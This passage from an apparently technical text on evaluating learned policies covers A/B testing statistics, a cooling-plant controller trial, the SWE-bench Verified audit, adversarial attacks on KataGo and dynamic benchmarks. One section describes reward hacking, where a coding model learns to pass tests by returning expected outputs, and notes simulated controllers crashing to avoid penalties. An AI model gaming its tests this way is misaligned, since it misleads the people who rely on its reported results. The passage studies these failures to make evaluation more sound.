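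When the policies differ in true value, part of the winner's lead is real. If the true values are normally distributed with standard deviation τ and the estimation errors with standard deviation σ, the real fraction of the lead is on average τ²/(τ² + σ²). With 20 policies and both τ and σ at 0.02, the winner looks 0.053 better than the average candidate but is about 0.026 better, and it is still the right one to pick. Picking the highest estimate cannot explain most of the exaggeration at Spotify, because the best estimator there overrated all 11 new policies, including those it ranked lowest.

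The simplest remedy is to estimate the winning policy's value again from fresh data. An engineer can choose a policy using half the users in a log and score it on the other half. Selection does not bias the second estimate, but halving the data raises the standard error from 0.02 to about 0.028. Komorowski and colleagues had fresh data from other hospitals' records.

Ranking policies by their lower confidence bounds penalises policies with little evidence in the log. The bounds must also account for the number of policies compared. If each of 20 independent bounds has a 5 per cent chance of lying above the true value, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. To be 95 per cent confident in all 20, the engineer needs 99.75 per cent confidence in each. With a standard error of 0.02, this puts each bound 0.056 below its estimate, compared with 0.033 at 95 per cent confidence.

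A company can also test several finalists live. At Spotify, the best offline method's top choice came second in the live test. The method could not statistically distinguish that policy from six others, but the group of seven included the five that did best live. Gruson and colleagues suggest simulating many rankings from the estimates and their shared errors, and choosing finalists by how often each ranks near the top. The live winner's measured gain will also be slightly too high, but this hardly matters with over 40 million records per policy.

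### Policies that never reach a live test

*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes evaluation in practice as a funnel, in which offline estimates remove most candidates and only a few reach a live experiment. Alves and colleagues also treat offline estimates as a way to screen policies, not as a guarantee of how they will rank live. Published comparisons of offline and live results therefore mostly cover policies that had already passed an offline screen.

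Deploying only the policies with the best offline estimates can make those estimates look less predictive than they are. If estimates and live results have a correlation of 0.7 across 200 candidates but only the top 5 go live, the expected correlation among those 5 is only about 0.3, because their estimates are all high and close together. The screen may have correctly removed many bad policies among the other 195, but there are no live results to confirm it.

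Choosing which policies to test live can also make offline estimates look more accurate than they are. Estimates are least reliable for policies that differ greatly from the logging policy, and a careful company seldom tries those on its users. There are also no live results for good policies that an offline screen rejected, so the 16 per cent of real gains missed at Criteo counts only policies that went live. A company could measure the gains it misses this way by running small live tests of a few randomly chosen rejected policies, though the users in those tests would probably get worse recommendations.

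## Testing on real users and live systems

Offline estimates can reduce hundreds of candidate policies to a few. Engineers usually release those few in stages to find out how they behave with real people or machines. A new policy first runs beside the old one without acting. It then serves a small share of users, then enough for a statistical comparison, and finally everyone.

### From shadow running to rollback

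In *shadow running*, the new policy receives the same live inputs as the old one, and the system records what the new policy would have done, but only the old policy's decisions take effect. This is still offline evaluation, because the new policy does not act on anyone. A shadow run can reveal missing inputs, slow responses, forbidden actions and how often the two policies disagree. It cannot show how users would have responded to the new decisions, or what the new policy would do in states that the old policy never reaches. For example, if the old policy never lets a phone's badge count exceed five, a shadow run contains no decision made at a count of twelve, even if the new policy would often let the count climb that high.

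Releasing the new policy to about 1 per cent of users is the first stage at which its actions affect what it observes next. It is a good way to find serious faults. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a group of 10,000 users has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one affected user, and a group of 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance. A release of this size is too small to reveal small gains or faults that appear only under full load.

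The next step is a randomised A/B test. It assigns users to policies at random, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the policies. The test measures the average effect on the chosen metrics during the weeks it runs. It provides little evidence about rare harms or other metrics.

During gradual expansion, engineers increase the new policy's share of users in steps and watch for problems that depend on scale, such as overloaded servers. Pooling data from days with different shares can mislead. Suppose two policies are equally good, with response rates of 5 per cent on Friday and 3 per cent on Saturday, and a million people use the service each day. The new policy serves 1 per cent of users on Friday and 50 per cent on Saturday. Over both days its response rate is 3.0 per cent and the old policy's is 4.3 per cent, only because most of the new policy's users came on Saturday,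 when response rates were lower. Comparing the policies within each day and then averaging the differences removes the error.

Rollback means returning to the old policy. If a metric then recovers, that is further evidence that the new policy caused the problem. However, rollback does not undo every effect. For example, most people who turned off notifications in annoyance will leave them off. Rollback also requires a working copy of the old policy, which may no longer exist. The team behind Douyin's advertising bonuses had lost one of its old policies by the time it wanted to re-examine it.

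### How many users a test needs

For a metric such as the share of users who respond, a common rule gives the number of users needed in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the current rate and $d$ is the smallest difference the engineers want to detect. The difference between two measured rates has a variance of about $2p(1-p)/n$. For a test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of $d$, and a false alarm rate of only 5 per cent when the policies are identical, $d$ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives 15.7, which rounds up to the 16 in the rule.

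Detecting a rise from 5.0 to 5.1 per cent requires 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001² = 760,000 users in each group. Detecting a rise half as large would require four times as many, about three million. The rule gives the number of independent users. Ten visits by the same person carry less information than visits by ten people, so an analyst who treats every visit as independent will be too confident in the result.

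The two groups do not need to be the same size. If nearly everyone stays on the old policy, its rate is known almost exactly, and the new one needs only about 380,000 users. A service with ten million users could compare 1 per cent of them with the rest and reliably detect a change of about 0.2 percentage points. This test would catch a bad policy but miss most of the improvements that mature products still make.

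### Looking at results early

The false-alarm rate is 5 per cent only if the engineers analyse the results once, at a sample size fixed in advance. In practice they often check a dashboard every day and stop the test when the difference becomes significant. If two policies are identical and an engineer checks after each tenth of the planned users, the chance of finding a "significant" difference at some point is about 19 per cent. Chance differences grow and shrink as data accumulate, and this engineer stops when one is large. For the same reason, tests that stop early on a success tend to exaggerate the gain.

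The simplest remedy is to fix the length of the test in advance and look at the results only at the end. Engineers who want to look earlier can use a stricter threshold. With ten planned looks, requiring a significance level of about 1 per cent at each one keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, but makes the maximum sample about 30 per cent larger. Other designs set a very strict threshold at first and relax it towards the end, which adds only a few per cent to the sample. Engineers can also use *always-valid* confidence intervals, which are wide enough to stay valid however often anyone looks.

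It makes sense to stop a test for harm on weaker evidence than for success, because mistakenly stopping a good policy causes some delay, while continuing with a harmful one hurts users.

### When users affect one another

An A/B test assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on which policy other users have. Statisticians call such dependence *interference*. Suppose a delivery company's couriers can carry 1,000 orders an hour under any policy. A new policy sends couriers more promptly to half of the customers, who now receive 550 orders an hour while the other half receive 450. The test shows a gain of 22 per cent, but the couriers will still carry 1,000 orders an hour after the company releases the policy to everyone.

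Interference can also hide a real effect. If a new notification policy makes members of a social network comment more, their friends in the control group receive more notifications about comments and visit more often too. The two groups then differ less than two separate networks would if only one had the new policy.

One solution is to randomise *clusters*, such as whole towns or groups of friends, so that most people who affect one another have the same policy. This requires more users, because people in a cluster resemble each other. With $m$ users per cluster and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of two users in the same cluster, the required number of users grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For towns of 1,000 users and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 11, so the test that needed 760,000 users per group now needs 8.4 million.

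Another solution is a *switchback* design, which alternates the policies over time so that everyone in a town has the old policy for some hours and the new one for others. Couriers no longer move between the two groups, but each period starts with the queues left by the other policy. Longer periods reduce this carry-over but leave fewer periods to compare.

### Policies that learn during the test

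The notification policy that matched its predecessor at first and later outperformed it ran on Horizon, Facebook's reinforcement learning platform. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how the policy went from logged data to live users.

Facebook's earlier system predicted how likely a person was to click on a notification or interact with it, and combined the predictions into a score. The new policy instead estimated the long-term reward of sending or dropping each notification. Interactions and activity on Facebook counted as reward, and each notification sent carried a penalty. The policy sent a notification if the advantage of sending exceeded a threshold. A control program continually adjusted this threshold to keep the new policy's mix of sending and dropping close to the earlier system's. This helps make the comparison fair, since a policy can raise activity simply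 by sending more notifications.

During training, Horizon calculates six offline estimates of each candidate policy's value, including importance sampling, doubly robust estimation and MAGIC. Three of the six treat each step as a separate decision. The team includes them because they are simple, although they are biased for longer sequences. On one real dataset, the estimates predicted that a new policy would receive 1.5 to 1.8 times the reward of the logged system. Gauci and colleagues do not compare that prediction with a live result, so the example does not show how accurate the estimators are.

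After launch, the notification policy was retrained daily on tens of millions of its own decisions, some of them deliberately varied. Gauci and colleagues attribute its improvement to these data, which reduce errors in the estimated values of actions that were rare in the old log. This is plausible, and the team reports seeing the same pattern more generally. But users may also have needed time to adjust to the new mix of notifications. Adding a third group of users, served by a copy of the new policy frozen on the first day, would separate the two explanations.

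A single average summarises such a test poorly. If the advantage grows evenly from zero to 4 per cent over four weeks, the average is 2 per cent, which doesn't describe the policy at either the start or the end of the test. A curve of weekly results is more useful, though each point is noisier. The curve may take time to rise, because Horizon's users may wait hours or days to learn the reward for a decision, and the policy cannot learn from it before then.

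A small test may underrate a policy that keeps learning, because a policy that serves 1 per cent of users gets only 1 per cent of the data it would collect after full release. If the old policy also retrains, and both learn from a shared log, each benefits from the other's experiments, and the comparison no longer measures how either would perform alone. Keeping separate training data for each group avoids this.

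### Effects that arrive after the test

In the example of the hasty and patient notification policies, a test that stopped after step 1 would favor the hasty policy, which drives the user away.

A gradual loss of users is harder to notice than a sudden one. Suppose a new policy raises visits per active user by 2 per cent, but the share of users who permanently turn off notifications rises from 0.5 to 1 per cent a month, and those users stop visiting. A two-week test shows a gain of nearly 2 per cent. The losses cancel the gain after about four months, and after a year the new policy gets 4 per cent fewer visits than the old one would.

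Running every test for a year would be impractical, but the cause of the loss is visible much earlier. Over two weeks, about 0.5 per cent of users would turn off notifications instead of 0.25 per cent, and roughly 10,000 users per group are enough to detect that difference. But it is hard to know in advance which early signs predict later losses. Companies can also keep a small random group on the old policy for months after release, which measures slow effects directly but denies that group any real improvement.

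At Facebook, a second Horizon policy decided which notifications to send to people who manage pages. Earlier models had raised page managers' activity but lowered quality measures such as the click rate. The engineers trained the new policy on several weeks of data so that it could account for delayed responses. After deployment, daily, weekly and monthly metrics improved, and notification quality did not fall. Even monthly metrics would miss a change that takes a year. Favourable short tests can mislead in other products too, as OpenAI found with a 2025 update to its chatbot GPT-4o.

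### Cooling two buildings

A building's cooling plant cannot be split into a treatment group and a control group. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) faced this problem at a plant that cooled several buildings on a university campus and at another that served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. DeepMind and Google developed the learning controller with Trane, which supplies building management systems.

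In such a plant, *chillers* cool water that circulates through the buildings and absorbs heat from the air, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Trane's existing controller followed fixed rules about which machines to run and at what temperatures. The new controller chose up to twelve settings every five minutes, and its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

The team had no accurate simulator, and the historical data came from a controller that almost never varied some of its settings. Models trained on this data predicted energy use well but ignored the effect of the actions, which made them useless for choosing actions. So the engineers wrote tests based on a few dozen known relationships. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at low load, so a good model should predict that turning one off saves energy. A combined score on these tests became the main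 criterion for deploying a new model, and the team accepted somewhat larger prediction errors in exchange for a better score.

Luo and colleagues alternated between the old and new controllers, usually daily, for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict daily alternation gives each controller about the same number of each day of the week. They discarded data from the two hours after every switch, when the plant still showed the effects of the previous controller. They also sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within the same category, and averaged the differences, weighting each category by the time spent in it.

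An invented example shows why the sorting matters. The old controller uses 400 kilowatts in mild hours and the new one uses 340, a saving of 15 per cent. In hot hours they use 800 and 760, a saving of 5 per cent. If 70 per cent of the new controller's hours are mild but only half of the old one's are, their averages are 466 and 600 kilowatts, an apparent saving of 22 per cent. Averaging the mild-hour and hot-hour savings, weighted by each category's share of all hours (60 and 40 per cent), gives 11 per cent.

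The new controller had several safeguards. Its actions had to satisfy 59 constraints, such as the permitted range of a water temperature, and software removed every option that would break one. Another 24 constraints applied to later sensor readings, which the controller could only predict, so it could not guarantee meeting them. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the controller added a safety margin that grew with the spread of their outputs. The building management system ran its own safety checks on each action and could change it.

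The old controller took over automatically if a violation exceeded the tolerated amount or if the new controller found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the new controller off at any time, but only a person at Trane could switch it back on. The constraints also needed testing, because some contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Others forbade things the old controller did routinely, and the team relaxed these after comparing the two controllers' decisions.

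The measured savings were about 9 per cent at the university and 13 per cent at the commercial complex, and the new controller met the sensor constraints about as often as the old one. Part of the savings came from the new controller often running the cooling towers harder, which used more energy in the towers but saved a larger amount in the chillers. This physical explanation makes it less likely that the savings are an artefact of the weather.

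The figures are a less certain guide to savings elsewhere. Each comparison uses at most about 45 days of data per controller, and the five-minute readings within a day are far from independent. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, so they would probably be smaller in a hot summer. But the team had tuned the old controller before the test, so savings over a typical plant might be larger. Hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run, so the figures don't measure the learning algorithm alone. The reward also counted only the cooling plant's energy. If warmer water made fans elsewhere in the building use more energy, the whole building would save less.

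The savings grew over time, and the team offers three possible explanations: more data, software fixes during the test, and autumn weather. The test design does not let us separate their effects. Learning from the live plant also carried a subtle risk, because the controller could learn to compensate for a faulty sensor. One chiller's sensor read two degrees Fahrenheit too high, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47 degrees to get water at the permitted 45. Once someone recalibrated the sensor, the same setting would produce water that was too warm until the model adapted.

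### Making tests smaller

Two versions of a policy often make nearly the same decisions. If they differ for only one user in ten, the other nine add only noise to the comparison. Suppose an overall gain of 0.1 percentage points comes entirely from that tenth, whose response rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent. If the comparison includes only these users, the sample-size rule gives about 7,600 of them per group. Finding that many takes a total of 76,000 users per group, instead of the 760,000 needed when everyone is compared. To identify the affected users, the system must record what the other policy would have done for each user, as in a shadow run.

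When policies choose at random, the same idea works with probabilities. Sakhi and colleagues and Konishi and colleagues start from different arguments, and for single decisions with equal groups they arrive at the same formula:

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i)+\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i)}\;r_i$$

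The sum includes the users in both groups. An action that both policies choose equally often gets a weight of zero. An action that only one policy ever chooses gets a weight of 1 or −1, as in an ordinary A/B test, so weights cannot become very large as they can in off-policy evaluation.

Suppose 5.5 per cent of users respond to morning reminders and 4.5 per cent to evening ones. The old policy sends 50 per cent of its reminders in the morning and the new policy sends 60 per cent, so their true response rates are 5.0 and 5.1 per cent. The weights are 0.09 for morning reminders and −0.11 for evening ones, and the weighted estimate has a variance about 95 times smaller than the difference between the group averages. It would need about 8,000 users per group to be as precise as that difference is with 760,000.

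This example is unusually favourable. In simulations with ten actions, Sakhi and colleagues reduced the variance by a factor of 19 to 28 for very similar policies, about 3 for moderately similar ones and 1.1 to 1.2 for very different ones. Konishi and colleagues simulated tests using real viewing data from a Chinese video app. Their method needed 100 to 200 records to reduce wrong choices of policy to 5 per cent of trials, while the usual comparison needed 350 to 400.

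The method of Sakhi and colleagues has less of an advantage on long sequences. If the new policy has a 10 per cent chance at each step of doing something the old one never does, only 12 per cent of its histories are still possible under the old policy after 20 steps. The method then gains almost nothing for a reward that arrives at the end, such as a purchase, though it is no worse than an ordinary test if the action probabilities are correct. When the team had to estimate the probabilities from data, errors accumulated over the steps, and the version with the lowest theoretical variance failed on the longest sequences. A more cautious version beat the ordinary comparison at every length up to 32 steps. The method also assumes that users do not affect one another, so it does not solve interference.

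Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, change the experiment itself. Instead of running either policy, they choose each action with a probability proportional to

$$\left|\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\right|\sqrt{u(s,a)}$$

where $u(s,a)$ measures how uncertain the reward remains after a model trained on old logs has predicted it. The test concentrates on actions that the policies disagree about and whose results are hard to predict. In simulations it needed 39 to 51 per cent of the traffic of a balanced test that already used the formula above. The true difference was half a percentage point, and with 10,000 decisions the new design detected it in 21 to 38 per cent of trials, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for an ordinary A/B test. Most of these tests would therefore still have missed the difference.

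The test is efficient, but no user experiences the new policy as it would run after release, so it can only estimate the average reward of single decisions and cannot show how the policy behaves over a series of them. Evidence for all three methods comes from simulated tests, and a company that used them would probably still want to follow them with an ordinary release.

### Consent and harm to test users

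Konishi and colleagues mention that a poor candidate can harm users during a test. The usual defence is that releasing it untested would harm more of them. The notification policy in the example doubles the number of people who turn notifications off. If it were tested on 10,000 users, about 25 additional people would turn them off in two weeks, compared with about 25,000 if it were released immediately to ten million. The argument is sound if the company would otherwise have released the policy. It is weaker if the old policy worked well and the new one is mainly meant to raise revenue, because the test users then bear a risk for someone else's benefit.

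Few users know they are taking part in an experiment. People who accept a website's general terms have rarely agreed in any meaningful sense to a particular test. Asking each person would be more respectful, but it would make the results harder to interpret, since volunteers differ from other users and may behave differently when they know about the test. A general notice and an easy way to opt out seem sufficient for a change in the order of a film list. They are not sufficient for a policy that sets drug doses, and medical researchers normally need an ethics committee's approval and patients' consent. Many systems fall between these cases, including chatbots that talk to people in distress.

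A test can also affect people who did not agree to it. In the cooling experiments, the plant's operators could stop the new controller, but the apartment residents and clinic patients could not. The limits on water temperature protected them instead. On Interstate 24, the drivers behind the automated cars were also part of the experiment, and the researchers could hardly have asked them all for consent beforehand.

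More efficient tests have the advantage of exposing fewer people, but Gupta and Maji's design shows users the disputed actions more often than either policy would. It also makes 5 per cent of its choices uniformly at random. Random choices are harmless for songs but could be dangerous for medicines, so engineers would have to remove unsafe actions first.

An average can also hide harm. If a policy helps 99 per cent of users a little and seriously hurts 1 per cent, the average result may still look like a success. Engineers can check results separately for groups likely to be vulnerable, or leave those groups out of early stages, although leaving them out means the first evidence about them comes after release. It also helps to write down before the test which results will end it, and to give someone outside the product team the power to stop it. The plan should also cover repair, because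 rolling back the policy does not turn notifications back on for people who turned them off, and someone has to decide whether to contact them.

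## Fixed and evolving test sets

Engineers usually run a policy on a test set before a live test and again after every change. A test set is a collection of situations or tasks with a rule for scoring what the policy does. It might contain 1,000 simulated user histories for a notification policy, or 500 programming problems for a chatbot that writes software. Some teams leave the set unchanged for years, while others add or replace items as the policy or the world changes.

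A fixed test set makes scores comparable. Anyone can repeat the test, and a rule such as "no release below 400 out of 500" means the same in March as in September. Using the same items for both versions of a policy also reduces noise in the comparison. Suppose the old version solves 400 of 500 items and the new one solves 410, having gained 15 and lost 5. The standard error of the difference is about 4.5 items, so the gain of 10 is probably real. If each version had its own random sample of 500 items, the standard error would be about 12, and the gain could easily be luck.

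### How a fixed test decays

Every reported score gives the developer some information about the correct answers. For example, a developer who knows nothing about the subject of a test with 500 yes-or-no questions could submit 101 sheets of random answers, reverse every sheet that scores below half, and then answer each question by majority vote over the sheets. The combined answers would score about 64 per cent on average, but the developer would still average only 50 per cent on new questions. Few people do this on purpose, but a team that keeps only the changes that raise its score is also fitting its system to the test, to a lesser degree.

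This effect can be smaller in practice than in theory. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) notes that researchers routinely work far outside the conditions under which a held-out test is statistically guaranteed to be valid, but that recent work has still found new support for fixed benchmarks.

Scores on fixed test sets also reach a ceiling. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that models reached the ceiling of GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year, although its creators had considered it beyond the methods of the time. Near the ceiling, a test can no longer separate good systems from better ones, and mistakes in its items account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

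### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request that the project later resolved. A model receives the report and the old code, and must change the code to pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three checking each one, and it became a standard measure of progress.

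In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether this was due to the models or the problems, the company audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the audited problems.

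In 35.5 per cent of cases, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description did not mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description did not mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three faults. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

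These percentages amount to 82 flawed problems, or 16.4 per cent of the whole set. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6 per cent, not far above the best score at the time.

Some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible for them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these, worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly request, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the project had added a parameter of that name in a later release. To look for such leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them,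 another model checked the strongest cases for such hints.

The audit does not show how many points the leaks added to scores overall. It also covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that inflate scores by accepting wrong solutions. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in which ones people use, but the problems are public and others can check its examples. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI also found leaks, though fewer and milder ones, in SWE-bench Pro, which it recommended instead at the time.

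### When the test is also the reward

Many language models now learn to program by reinforcement learning. The model writes code, a computer runs tests on it, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass. A flaw in the tests does more damage in training than it would if the tests were only used for measurement, because training makes the model more likely to write whatever passes.

Suppose 1 per cent of a model's attempts use a trick that always passes the test, such as recognising the test's inputs and returning the expected outputs. The rest are genuine attempts, half of which solve the problem and pass. The test overstates the model's success rate by one percentage point. Now suppose the model is trained against this test, and each round makes each approach more common in proportion to its pass rate. The trick passes twice as often as a genuine attempt, so the ratio of tricks to genuine attempts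 doubles every round. After ten rounds, the trick accounts for 91 per cent of attempts. The pass rate has risen from 50.5 to 96 per cent, while the share of attempts that solve the problem has fallen from 49.5 to 4 per cent.

Tests that reject correct solutions also distort training by rewarding a model for guessing or remembering the expected function name. Engineers cannot detect either problem from the pass rate, so they need separate tests that are never used in training. The early Interstate 24 controllers that crashed to avoid further penalties exploited a similar flaw in their reward. Those crashes were easy to see in the simulator, but code that cheats on a test may go unnoticed until someone reads it.

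### Why random tests miss rare failures

Even a fresh test with no errors says little about rare failures. If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of $N$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

After 10,000 runs without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In a system with a million uses a day, that would allow up to about 300 failures a day, so developers also try to forecast rare behaviour at the scale of use. The bound holds only if the runs are independent and cover the kinds of situation that the policy will meet. Running the same 500 items twenty times gives 10,000 runs but doesn't establish the bound for new situations.

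Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that random testing can miss rare failures. Their simulated humanoid, which had learned to stand, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 random episodes would have a 91 per cent chance of containing no falls. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one would require about 330,000 episodes, more than the humanoid had needed for training.

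### Searching for failures

Uesato and colleagues guided the search with a second neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting situation. The final policy fails too rarely to provide enough training examples for this predictor, so they used records of versions from earlier in training, which failed much more often. To find a failure, the algorithm draws many random starting situations, runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the policy fails.

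They tested the method on a simulated racing car and the humanoid, using five policies for each. The starting situation was the shape of the track for the car and a standing pose for the humanoid. The car failed if it hit a wall. For the car, random testing took a median of about 1,000 episodes to find a failure, and the guided search took 5. For the humanoid, the medians were 110,000 and 33. When the two methods were compared on each policy, the median reduction was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

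Failures found this way do not give a failure rate, because the algorithm favours situations in which the policy is likely to fail. Importance weights can correct for this, as they do with logged data. Each weight is the natural probability of a starting situation divided by the probability with which the tester chose it. Suppose one start in 1,000 is icy, and the policy fails in a tenth of icy starts and never elsewhere. In 1,000 random runs, the expected number of failures is 0.1. If the tester makes half the runs icy, about 50 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000, which is the true rate. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95 per cent reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

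They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid policy. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the experimenters could not rank those 36. The version they chose with the guided method was over three times more reliable than the one they would have chosen with random testing.

The method depends on the final policy failing in ways related to the failures of earlier versions. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may direct the search away from it. Replaying the starting situations that had caused failures during training was simpler but did even worse in this respect, because a policy can learn to handle those situations without becoming safe in similar ones. Both tasks were also simulations in which the tester could freely choose the starting situation, which is harder with real roads or people.

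### Beating KataGo

An adversary that acts throughout an episode can find failures that a search over starting situations would miss. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such adversaries against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Each adversary learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query the network's output for any position but could not see its weights.

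The first adversary got KataGo to end games too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games, but only against a version that chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers added a rule that prevented the mistake, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, which instead got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until just before the capture.

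KataGo plays better the more it searches before each move, which is measured in *visits*. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary won over 97 per cent of games against it. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games. Yet amateurs could easily beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

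KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but an adversary trained further against the new version started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and the other used a different type of neural network.

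| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

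The adversaries and amounts of training differed between rows, so the table does not show that one defence was better than another. The defences had some effect. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by FAR.AI, reports that the adversary that won 65 per cent against the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But newly trained adversaries beat every defence. Most of the successful adversaries still used rings, with variations in shape that a human would hardly notice. One used a new trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

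Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes much less computation than finding a new one. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. A team that fixes a failure and then repeats the same attack will therefore usually get a good result, even if a slightly different attack would still work. Known attacks become a fixed test, and a system can be fitted to them as to any other. Testing a fix properly requires a new search for attacks, and a report that no failure was found means little unless it states how much effort went into the search.

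### Tests that change

On Dynabench, a web platform launched by Facebook and several universities, contributors write items that the current model gets wrong, and other people check that the intended answers are right. Researchers use these items to test current models and train stronger ones, then start a new round with a better model. This evaluation is dynamic because the items change each round, and offline because the participants are testers rather than users of a deployed system.

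One of Dynabench's first tasks was to decide whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Models that scored above 90 per cent on older test sets scored no higher than 50 per cent on the second and third rounds of new items. These results date from 2021 or earlier, so they illustrate the method, not the ability of current models. As the models improved, contributors fooled them in fewer than one attempt in ten, which made each new item more expensive. Another task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and Kiela and colleagues found that people wrote more varied items for it when they edited a real review than when they invented a sentence.

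Another approach is to test each model on problems published after its training data end. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects new problems from programming contests for this purpose. Comparing results on older and newer problems can also reveal leaks of test problems into the training data. Suppose a model solves 70 per cent of the problems from before its cutoff and 55 per cent of those from after it. The newer problems may be harder. If another model, with a cutoff earlier than both groups, scores 60 and 57 per cent, greater difficulty seems to explain about 3 of the 15 points, and the other 12 suggest a leak. The method requires accurately reported cutoff dates and enough new problems. With 100 problems and a success rate near one half, the standard error is 5 points. The method also does not protect against new problems that closely resemble old ones.

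Live pairwise voting has no answer key to leak. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, users ask their own questions, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The votes determine a rating $R$ for each model, usually from a formula such as

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

With this formula, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent of votes. The questions change with what users want to ask, but users vote for the answer they prefer at first sight, which may be confident or flattering instead of correct. A single rating also hides weaknesses against particular opponents. In Go, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, a cycle that no set of three ratings can represent.

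### How much renewal can achieve

Shirali and colleagues asked whether a dynamic benchmark like Dynabench's leads to steadily better models. Their theory concerns classifiers and makes optimistic assumptions. It assumes that model builders can always produce a classifier whose error on the current data is within ε of the best possible, and that contributors can find all of the current model's failures, in their natural proportions. It also assumes that all labels are correct and that a perfect classifier exists. After each round, the organisers mix the original data with all the failures found so far, and the final answer is a majority vote of all the classifiers.

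If ε is zero, three rounds are enough for a vote without any errors. Each classifier avoids the mistakes of the earlier ones, so no two of the three are ever wrong together. For a positive ε, three rounds reduce the error from about ε to a multiple of ε². To see why, suppose the original data represent all cases of interest. The first classifier is wrong with probability at most ε. Its failures make up half the data for the second classifier, which can therefore be wrong on at most a share 2ε of them. Both are wrong together with probability at most 2ε². The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third classifiers and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote is wrong only if two of them are, so

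$$\Pr(\text{vote is wrong})\le 2\varepsilon^2+3\varepsilon^2+6\varepsilon^2=11\varepsilon^2$$

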